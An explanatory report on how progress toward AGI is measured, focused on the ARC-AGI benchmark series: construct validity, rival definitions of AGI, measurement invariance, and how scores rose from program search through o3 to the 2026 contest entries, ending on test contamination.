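# Measuring progress towards AGI when AI systems and their tests keep changing

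## What a general-intelligence benchmark claims to measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, unlike a program that can only play chess. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Researchers can't tell how close a system is to AGI by inspecting it, so they compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for administering and scoring them. Most benchmarks cover one skill, such as school arithmetic or fixing software bugs, but a few aim to measure general intelligence itself. The main example in this report is the ARC-AGI series (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), which François Chollet, then at Google, began in 2019 and which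 now has three versions.

A score on a general-intelligence benchmark has no fixed meaning, because AI systems change quickly, people get to know the tests, and researchers disagree about what AGI is.

### The parts of a benchmark

Whoever builds a benchmark has to settle four things: the tasks; the interface, meaning the form in which a system receives a task and hands back its answer; the scoring rule; and the human baseline, the human result that gives a system's score its scale. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, built ARC-AGI-1 out of coloured grids. Each task has a few demonstrations, 3.3 on average, and each demonstration pairs an input grid with an output grid. One hidden rule turns every input into its output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is an invented miniature, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

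```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
0 4 0     0 0 0       2 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 6
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 7  →  0 0 0       3 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     0 4 0       0 0 0     2 0 7       0 0 1
```

Coloured cells fall to the bottom of their column. A cruder rule, "copy each colour into the bottom row", also fits both demonstrations, but it fails on the test input, where the right-hand column holds both a 6 and a 1 and the bottom row has room for only one. Someone who thinks of the cells as solid objects will rest the 6 on the 1, which gives 0 0 0 in the top row, 0 0 6 in the middle and 3 0 1 at the bottom.

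Real tasks have harder rules and larger grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, but they draw on the same kind of knowledge: objects hold together and don't pass through each other, small numbers add up, and shapes have an inside and an outside. Chollet took the list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans know from birth, and left out language and anything people learn at school.

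The system receives grids of symbols and must return a grid of symbols, choosing its height and width as well as its contents. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though Chollet allowed three tries per test grid. The final score is the share of tasks solved. At first, the human baseline consisted of only three people with high IQs, at least one of whom had solved each task.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with new tasks in the same format as the first version. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the new tasks required solvers to chain several steps, apply rules in sequence and treat some shapes as symbols. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, maintains the series and reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

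ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and changed the interface and the scoring rule as well. A task is now a small turn-based game with at least six levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo, or click a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans, so blind trial and error lowers it, but any thinking a model does between actions doesn't affect the count.

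### From a score to a claim about ability

Arguments about a benchmark score are usually about what it implies, rather than the number of correct answers. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a system that answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, or 75%. Someone might infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which anyone with the textbook can check. The inference that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is much harder to justify, because mathematical reasoning is a *construct*, an ability that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly.

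Interpreting an ARC-AGI score requires even more inferences. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 hidden tasks. We can conclude that it would solve about 60% of fresh tasks from the same makers only if we trust that the 100 were a fair sample and that neither the system nor its developers had seen them. We can conclude that it can infer new rules from a handful of examples only if we rule out other ways of arriving at the right grid. *PotARCin* (2026) addresses this second inference. In Chollet's sense, the demonstrations are a solver's experience and the rule it infers is the skill, so *PotARCin* tests whether a solver that produced the correct output can use the same rule again in closely related applications.

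The last step, from "infers new rules" to "is closer to AGI", requires a definition of AGI that includes this ability and some idea of how much it matters compared with everything else. Testing can't provide either. In support of this step, Chollet argued that a system that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from demonstrations alone, since it would start from the same basic knowledge as people, though he called his claims "highly speculative".

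### Construct validity

Psychologists have faced this problem for decades, because personality and intelligence can't be observed directly in people either. They use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. For a written driving test, the construct is something like safe driving, but the questions cover road signs and stopping distances, and someone with a good memory may be able to pass after an evening with the booklet.

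*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the main schools of thought. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a web of relations to other constructs and to things people can observe, which they called a "nomological network". If the written driving test measures safe driving, high scorers should do well with an examiner in the car and have fewer accidents, and their scores should have little to do with how fast they read. Researchers check whether these predictions hold, and if they don't, either the test or the theory needs revising.

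Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of test scores, rather than to the test itself. In their view, validating an interpretation such as "this person may drive alone" means stating the assumptions that lead from the score to the licence and giving evidence for each. The same written test can therefore be good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they drive safely. Messick also included the consequences of using the test in judging validity. Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is stricter, requiring that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

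Three kinds of evidence recur in this work. Convergent evidence is agreement between a test and other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a weak relation between the test and measures of things outside the construct. Predictive evidence is the test's success in forecasting a later outcome, such as accidents in a driver's first year.

Freiesleben recommends Cronbach and Meehl's approach for language models. Borsboom's would require showing that something inside a model is its reasoning ability and causes its scores, and research into model internals has so far mostly isolated narrower things, such as the mechanism for addition. Messick and Kane give little help in defining "reasoning". But the best-developed network of relations for reasoning describes humans, and Freiesleben accepts that these relations may not carry over to models. In people, reasoning tends to go with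 working memory and the ability to recall what they have learned, but a model could have one without the others. For every test borrowed from psychology, it is therefore an open question whether equally able systems of different kinds get equal expected scores, a property called measurement invariance.

ARC-AGI-1 initially had almost none of this evidence. Chollet listed "Test validity is not established" among its weaknesses and wanted large studies on humans to address this. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, later compared language models' ARC-AGI scores with their results on LMArena, which ranks models by human users' preferences, and found that users did not necessarily prefer the model with the higher ARC score. This is evidence against ARC as a predictor of user satisfaction, but weaker evidence against it as a measure of reasoning, since users may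 like an answer for its tone or layout.

### Three definitions of the target

**Efficiency at learning.** Chollet's starting point is that skill is a poor sign of intelligence in machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with some general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. A chess program needs no such ability. Its developers can write the skill in by hand or supply unlimited practice, and in Chollet's phrase they "buy" performance. So he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks nobody prepared it for. Simplified, each task contributes:

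skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level the system's finished solution reaches on test cases. Priors are the part of a good solution that the system already contains before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution still missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly. In the miniature above, that program might be "copy each colour into the bottom row", and the difficulty lies in getting from that rule to the idea of falling objects. Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty in the same way, by the length of the shortest computer program needed, as a share of the length of the solution. The full formula also averages over the different courses that training might take, weights each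 task by how much one values it, and averages over all tasks in a chosen scope.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task of difficulty 0.5. A conventional benchmark would give them the same score. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.1, so its contribution is (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2. The second had priors of 0.4 and needed experience of 0.4, so its contribution is (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5.

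Nobody can compute the formula for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. ARC-AGI-1 is a stand-in that is meant to hold the denominator steady by giving every test-taker the same few demonstrations and assuming no prior knowledge beyond the Core Knowledge list. Chollet acknowledges that it does not quantify generalization difficulty. One of the main doubts about the design is whether the denominator stays steady for a model that has trained on much of the internet.

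The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition does not depend on what current models do, but the foundation aims its tests at the gap that remains between current systems and AGI, and it calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". A new version of the test can therefore be much harder for machines than the last without any change in what AGI means.

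Another criticism is that the definition is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it. Chollet himself claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that thinks at least as broadly and skillfully as a well-educated adult. Its list of human abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistics on human test results. The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each domain is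 worth 10% of the total score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

Weighting the domains equally and adding up their scores are both choices. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A simple sum lets high scores in other domains make up for that zero. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives the same model zero overall. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against letting strong domains make up for weak ones, because in people a severe deficit in one domain usually impairs overall functioning, and it recomputes models' scores under a range of averaging rules.

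Hendrycks and colleagues fix the domains and the human standard but leave the test items open, so that testers can use the best evaluations available at the time. The definition therefore doesn't depend on any one dataset staying current, but two testers might not run the same test.

Psychology does not dictate a single list of faculties, either. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also arrive at ten, but theirs are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They would measure speed, which makes up a tenth of the other battery, separately. They propose to test a system on private tasks, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report where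 the system falls among those people on each faculty. This produces a profile with no total score. When they wrote, tests for metacognition, attention, learning, and social cognition had large gaps. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public hackathon to build the missing tests.

**Paid work.** OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition needs no theory of the mind, and it bears directly on people's jobs. But which work is economically valuable keeps changing. If software does bookkeeping for pennies, bookkeeping becomes a smaller share of what people pay for, and new kinds of work replace it. The definition also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score from their test battery does not directly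 predict automation, so it can't replace evidence of how well systems do paid work.

OpenAI has described AGI in more than one way. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", which is closer to the idea of a test battery. The charter dates from 2018, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

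Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on human abilities and skill acquisition, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on machines replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is an illustration and hardly a finding. Its point about unstated conditions is still sound, because "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, on which tasks, or with how much time and help.

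Dhar and colleagues would rather drop intelligence and measure generality, which they define as a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This avoids any claim about a hidden trait, but someone still has to choose the distribution, which brings back most of the original disagreement.

### How existing benchmarks measure up

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no dataset can measure general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum of everything in the world and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. They examined ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English language tasks. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. GLUE's makers gathered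 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then narrowed the list using practical criteria such as licensing. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, the company announced "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues wrote about claims to general vision or general language understanding, not AGI, so their argument applies only partly to ARC-AGI. They objected that benchmark makers pick convenient tasks without a theory of the ability, but Chollet had a theory, and so did Hendrycks and colleagues. Their other objection, that a finite collection of tasks cannot represent an unlimited ability, applies to a thousand grid puzzles as much as to a million photographs. Raji and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should stick to concrete, well-scoped tasks, and that researchers should study broad abilities by other means, such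 as error analysis and adversarial testing. Salaudeen and colleagues are more lenient, accepting that a test that falls short as a measure of reasoning can still support a narrower claim, provided people claim no more than that. This rule seems more useful for ARC-AGI, because it is worth knowing that a system can infer abstract rules from a few examples, even if it doesn't follow that the system is generally intelligent.

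The weakness is widespread. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that:

- 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, which leaves about a fifth that did not, and 47.8% of the definitions were contested;
- 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity;
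- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

ARC-AGI-1's original private set had 200 tasks. If we treat those tasks as a random sample, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so a three-point lead may be luck.

The review is limited by only moderate agreement between reviewers where two coded the same article, and by a sample that leaves out benchmarks companies released outside the conferences. It also counts whether authors gave evidence of validity, not whether that evidence was good. One worked example gives a careful reading of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its makers present as a probe of informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics and ask for more clarity where people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

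### What can change between two scores

If the best ARC score doubles in a year, the systems may have become better at inferring rules, which is what the benchmark is meant to detect. They may also have found a way to produce the correct grids that its designers did not foresee. Chollet worried from the beginning about "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

Chollet's design requires that neither the system nor its developers know the test tasks in advance. In 2019 hardly anyone had thought about coloured-grid puzzles like Chollet's. A developer in 2026 can study the public tasks and years of papers on how to solve them. So even if the private tasks are still secret, they are more familiar than they were, much as a new IQ test is to someone who has practised on fifty others.

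Changing the definition of AGI can change the conclusion even if every score stays the same. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that each time a computer did something clever, critics replied, "that's not thinking". Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a constantly moving goalpost and want to fix its definition. Chollet thinks the critics had a point, because they sensed that the intelligence lay with the programmers and not with the chess program. A definition can also become easier to meet, and Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets it influences company valuations and the timing of regulation.

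Each of these changes needs a different check. Evaluators can find out whether knowledge of the test has spread by running the same system on old tasks and on new ones that are equally difficult but unfamiliar in design. They can detect a shift in definition by comparing what people concluded from the same score in different years. An unforeseen route to the answers is the hardest change to catch, because it raises scores just as real progress would.

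## Why a new kind of system can change what a test measures

A test measures an ability only while using that ability is the easiest way to pass. Developers want high scores and will use whichever method takes the least effort. As long as inferring a rule from three examples is easier than any alternative, rising scores mean that systems are getting better at inferring rules. Once somebody builds a system that can pass more easily by another method, scores rise because of that method instead.

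### Chess before and after search programs

In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, thought that a machine that played chess well would have captured the core of human thought. The inference was reasonable for human players, because nobody can work through every line of play in their head, so a strong player has to judge which few moves deserve a closer look.

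Search programs don't have to choose so carefully. They list the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on to some depth. Then they rate the final positions with a formula and pick the move that leads to the best outcome the opponent can't prevent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, this way in 1997, examining about 200 million positions a second. Engineers and grandmasters had tuned its formula by hand, and it couldn't have played draughts without new programming.

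The rules of chess and the rating system stayed the same, and a rating still predicts who will win, whether the players are people or programs. But a high rating suggests a general ability to learn only when the player is human. Chollet makes this point when he argues that developers can use built-in knowledge or training data to give a system skill at a task without giving it that general ability.

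### Measurement invariance

Chess ratings lack measurement invariance with respect to general intelligence. The formal definition is:

P(score | ability, kind of system) = P(score | ability)

The left side is the probability of each possible score for a system of a given ability and kind. The right side leaves out the kind. If the two sides are equal at every level of ability, then once you know how able a system is, finding out how it works tells you nothing more about its likely score. In tests for people, the kinds are usually groups such as native and non-native speakers. An arithmetic test written as long stories fails the condition, because a pupil still learning the language will tend to score below a classmate who is equally good at arithmetic.

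Suppose two AI systems take a test of 100 puzzles, and a system's ability is its chance of working out a rule it has never seen. System A has seen none of the rules and has an ability of 0.6, so its expected score is 60. System B has an ability of only 0.2, but its training covered the rules behind 50 of the puzzles, and it gets all of those right from memory. It has to infer the rules for the other 50 and is expected to get 10 of them right, so its expected score is also 60.

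The formula fails here because a system with B's ability and none of its memories would expect a score of 20. In general, if a system recalls a share *f* of the rules and has ability *a*, its expected score is

100 × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*)

Testers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of points, because recalling half the rules adds 40 points to the score of a system with an ability of 0.2 but only 10 points to that of a system with an ability of 0.8. They would need to know *f*, which depends on training data that companies rarely disclose. If a tester guesses that B recalls 40% of the rules when it actually recalls 50%, they will estimate its ability at 0.33 instead of 0.2. A new set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules would separate the two systems, with A scoring 60 and B scoring 20, provided the makers could tell which rules are unfamiliar to B.

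### ARC-AGI-1 from program search to o3

The scores on ARC-AGI-1 come from different pools of tasks. Anyone can download the public tasks. Testers withhold the semi-private tasks from developers but show them to company models through an external interface, so those tasks could leak. They keep the private tasks under the tightest control.

The first contest, on the Kaggle competition platform in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search. Such a program has a library of operations written by a person, for example "rotate", "crop to the largest object" or "let everything fall". It tries each operation on the demonstrations, then every chain of two, then of three, and keeps any chain that turns all the inputs into the right outputs. A library of 100 operations gives a million chains of three and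 100 million chains of four, so there are soon too many chains to search for rules that need many steps. If the library included "let everything fall", the program could solve the earlier miniature with the falling cells in one step, but the idea that cells can behave like solid objects would have come from the programmer.

Base models, which answer without extended reasoning, did much worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, close to 0% for GPT-4, and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, compared with up to 50% for basic enumeration. Chollet took these results to show that a language model stores a huge number of small programs picked up from human writing, and responds to a prompt by fetching and running the one that fits. He called this "memorize, fetch, apply", and argued that no amount of it produces a program for a rule that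 is new to the model.

The foundation wrote in 2026 that the latest base models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as examples of base models, but both came out in early 2025, so for newer base models the claim rests mostly on the foundation's word. A newer open model gives a rough idea of how much reasoning adds. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) cites the foundation's measurements of Qwen3.8-27B on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks, where it scored 22.8% at the low reasoning setting and 42.4% at a much higher one. The weights were the same both times, but the low setting still allows some reasoning, so 22.8% isn't a base-model score.

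In 2024 deep learning did well for the first time, through test-time training. A team called the ARChitects had fine-tuned a language model to write grids as text. For each new task, their program trained the model further on that task's demonstrations before generating an answer. In a common version of the technique, the program hides one demonstration, has the model predict it from the rest, and corrects the model's weights. Three demonstrations provide three such exercises, rotating and reflecting the grids increases the number to 24, and swapping colours adds more. The ARChitects' program collected several candidate answers and favoured those to which the model still assigned high probability after the task was rotated or reflected. It scored 53.5% on the private tasks.

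The best score of any kind rose from 33% to 55.5% during that contest, which ARC Prize (2024) had set up to find out whether AGI needs new ideas. Entrants to a second leaderboard could use frontier models and about 1,000 times as much computing power, but ARC Prize was surprised to find that their scores stayed close to those in the offline contest. This is some evidence that method mattered more than scale.

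One entry on the second leaderboard complicates any simple account of base models. Jeremy Berman put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have counted as a base model on its own, inside an evolutionary search. The model wrote many candidate programs, and the system kept refining the more promising ones. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a survey and test of such methods, reports a score of 53.6%. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports that a later version, which used plain English instructions instead of Python functions, scored 79.6% at $8.42 per task.

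Two weeks after Berman's first record, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. The extra compute went into making 1,024 attempts per task instead of 6. The published token totals work out to about 56,000 tokens, or word fragments, per attempt in both settings. ARC Prize's revised estimates put the cost per task at about $26 for the lower setting and $4,560 for the higher one, compared with the roughly $5 per task it had paid people.

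Chollet concluded that "architecture is everything", since spending more on GPT-4 could not have produced these results. He speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of written reasoning while it works on a task, and that a second component rates how promising each one is. Each chain is a kind of program in plain language. If he is right, o3 can combine fragments it already has into something new, which a base model can't do in one pass.

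### Unlike systems on the same tests in 2026

By 2026 the contest had moved on to ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize required open-source entries and allowed no internet access during evaluation, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams entered the two Kaggle competitions and that the organisers published the results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private tasks, up from a best score of 24.03% a year earlier. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports that Chen's score was on the hidden part of the test. Three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

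Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which is any extra computation or learning on a task during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system. It runs several copies of an open reasoning model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as coding agents. For a grid puzzle, each agent writes programs that might transform the inputs correctly and tests them in its own workspace. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. For an ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and the scripts it can reuse. The system does not train on the test games. It scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards.

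The name "public leaderboard" is confusing because on ARC-AGI-2 it shows scores on 120 semi-private tasks, which contestants never see. Scores on a separate set of 120 private tasks decide the prizes. Neither set overlaps with the 120 public evaluation tasks, which anyone can download.

Smaller and more unusual systems solved some of the same tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award, has about 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It learns only from ARC-style puzzles and improves its answer over many passes. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-3 had scored zero, and about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A successor in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) scored 50.0% and 8.3% on the same two tests. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and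 a half on one graphics card. It learned from the training puzzles and the demonstrations from the evaluation puzzles, and scored 44% on the public tasks. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treated the puzzles as pictures and used a standard image network, again with no training outside ARC.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network, built to find out how far one can get without deep learning. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses a task's demonstrations, so a short rule that explains every pair ranks above a long list of exceptions. An evolutionary search proposes the programs, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge ideas such as objects. Each task takes 30 seconds of processor time and costs $0.000035, and people can read every step. AlexNot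 scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, the equivalent of 16 out of 120.

Case and Danger compare that figure with the leading private scores of 2025, but public and hidden tasks may not be equally hard. On ARC-AGI-1, o3's cheaper setting scored 82.8% on the public tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. They take this as evidence that symbolic and neural methods work better together. However, Nguyen and Trinh averaged 28.96% over repeated runs of the released NVARC model, and their repeated runs of identical NVARC set-ups had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The combined system's score comes from a single run and is only 2.6 points above that average, so the gain could be partly luck.

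| System | How it works | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's winning entry | Open-source, offline | Private | 91.25% |
| Frieder's agents | Reasoning model that writes and tests programs | Semi-private | 87.22% |
| Nguyen and Trinh's best | Same reasoning model with a program checker | Semi-private | 56.67% |
| 76-million-parameter model | Trained from scratch | Semi-private | 35.69% |
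| Nguyen and Trinh's NVARC | Language model retrained on each task | Semi-private | 33.06% (mean of five runs) |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Symbolic search and neural network together | Semi-private | 31.53% |
| AlexNot | Symbolic search | Public | 13.33% |
| *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* | Small network trained on ARC puzzles | Public | 8.3% |

Even the semi-private scores in the table don't all measure the same ability. The 12-hour limit on four modest graphics cards is part of the test. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that Qwen3.8-27B can write about 62,000 tokens per test input in that time, enough for one long attempt but not two. Their first version of this system scored 26.81%, and they raised that to 44.03%, about the level the foundation had measured for the original model with no time limit. They trained the model on its own correct solutions, but most of the gain came from how they ran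 it. They cut off overlong reasoning, started every first attempt before any second one, and had the model write a program after each answer and check the program on the demonstrations. So invariance can also fail in the other direction, when a slow model scores below its ability.

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) recommends that comparisons between ARC systems state how new the tasks are to each system and how much the system adapts to them. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) gives a reason for this. A network that trains on hundreds of variants of one puzzle with no pretraining is doing a different task from a pretrained model that adapts to a dozen variants, even if both produce the same grid.

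### Three readings of a sudden rise

A jump in scores can mean that systems have gained the ability the test is supposed to measure. It can also mean that they have found a shortcut, a trick that gives the right answers on these tasks but fails when the tasks are altered slightly. Or the systems may be solving the tasks properly, but the tasks require less than their makers claimed. Deep Blue is an example of the third case. It played real chess and could handle positions nobody had seen before, but chess turned out to need less general intelligence than people had thought.

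These readings lead to different predictions. If systems have gained the ability, they should also succeed on tests of it that look nothing like the original. If they are relying on a shortcut, their scores should drop on new tasks in the same style that block the shortcut. If the test was too narrow, scores should hold up on new tasks in the same style, but very limited systems should also be able to pass. More than one reading can be partly right.

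The small networks' results are good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 was narrower than claimed. A network with 7 million parameters that can only solve coloured-grid puzzles got nearly half the public tasks right. Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. If so, a system can learn the concepts in advance and then only needs to recognise which ones a new puzzle combines. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* observes that fairly shallow image networks solve a large part of ARC-AGI-1, but that this doesn't establish which kinds of reasoning the individual tasks require. The small networks score only about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the longer chains of steps in the newer tasks require something more.

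The rise on ARC-AGI-2 from 24% to 91% in a year is harder to classify. Better tuning of the 2025 approach can't account for most of it. Nguyen and Trinh raised the NVARC model's score from 28.96% to 33.06% with more training on real tasks and better scheduling, while systems built on newer reasoning models scored much higher on the same hardware. Frieder's agents did well on both grid puzzles and interactive games with one underlying model, which gives some support to the view that the rise reflects greater ability.

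However, the foundation believes that frontier models have trained, deliberately or not, on enough ARC-like puzzles to cover much of the space of possible tasks. ARC-AGI-2 also suits coding agents unusually well, because an agent can run its program on the demonstrations and immediately see whether it works. The foundation says that reasoning models can automate a domain when they have enough knowledge of it and can check exactly whether an answer is right. A manager deciding whom to hire has no such check. So the new systems may have gained a more limited ability to find rules when a program can test them, which is useful but narrower than the ability to learn any skill a person can.

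### Did ARC-AGI-1 detect the arrival of reasoning models?

Chollet and the foundation think ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning systems, and they count this as the benchmark's main achievement. Between 2020 and 2024, language models became much larger and better at most tests, but the scores of OpenAI's base models on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Scores then rose sharply when models began to use their time on a task differently. On a test that mostly rewarded knowledge, scores would have risen steadily throughout. The foundation calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark at the time to identify the change precisely, and ARC Prize (2025) wrote that it "pinpointed the arrival" of reasoning systems. Later events fit this account. The foundation credits the new reasoning ability with making coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex useful, so the jump in scores came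 before a practical change that steady progress on other tests had not singled out.

The counterargument is that a score of around 80% couldn't identify a reasoning model by itself, because other kinds of system also scored high. Test-time training had already reached 53.5% on the private tasks without a reasoning model. In the same post as o3's result, ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could reach 81% on the private tasks. That is above o3's score at its lower-compute setting, though o3 was tested on a different set. Few people would call the ensemble an early form of general intelligence. People recognised o3 as something new because they already knew what kind of system it was.

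Program search, test-time training, Berman's evolving programs and o3's long chains of reasoning all do substantial work on a task after seeing it, while base models do very little. ARC-AGI-1 therefore seems to have been sensitive to test-time adaptation. But brute-force search over hand-written operations also adapts in this sense, and Chollet doesn't regard that as intelligence. So the benchmark measured something broader than fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot.

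Even with 1,024 samples, o3 missed about 9% of the public tasks, which ARC Prize described as straightforward for humans. If o3 had solved puzzles the way people do, its mistakes should have been mainly on the puzzles people find hard. When two groups get similar total scores but miss different questions, psychologists take it as a warning that the test may not be measuring the same thing in both. Chollet wrote that o3 was not AGI and that these failures indicated fundamental differences from human intelligence. He expected o3 to score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2, and a smart person to score over 95% without training.

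The biggest gap in the evidence is how much of o3's score came from training on ARC puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training set, which was allowed because ARC Prize publishes those tasks for developers to train on. As a result, o3 may have differed from GPT-4o in both reasoning and ARC training, and the ARChitects' result shows how much ARC training can raise the score of a language model that doesn't reason at length. Separating the two effects would require scores from a base model and a reasoning model, each with and without ARC training. At the time of the announcement, ARC Prize had not tested an o3 without that training. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested, so testing the released model would not show how much the training contributed to the original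 score.

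## How systems become tuned to a known test, and how maintainers guard against it

OpenAI trained o3 on public ARC puzzles, which the rules allowed. But a test of how well systems handle unfamiliar problems becomes less informative once the problems are familiar, and developers can make them familiar in several ways, some without seeing any hidden tasks.

### Test items in the training data

*Contamination* means that test items or their answers are in a system's training data. It often happens by accident. Researchers post a benchmark's questions on a code-sharing site, others discuss the answers in papers and blog posts, and a company collects all of it while gathering web text to train a language model. Filtering out exact copies of the questions helps, but it misses translated or reworded versions and worked solutions that don't repeat the question.

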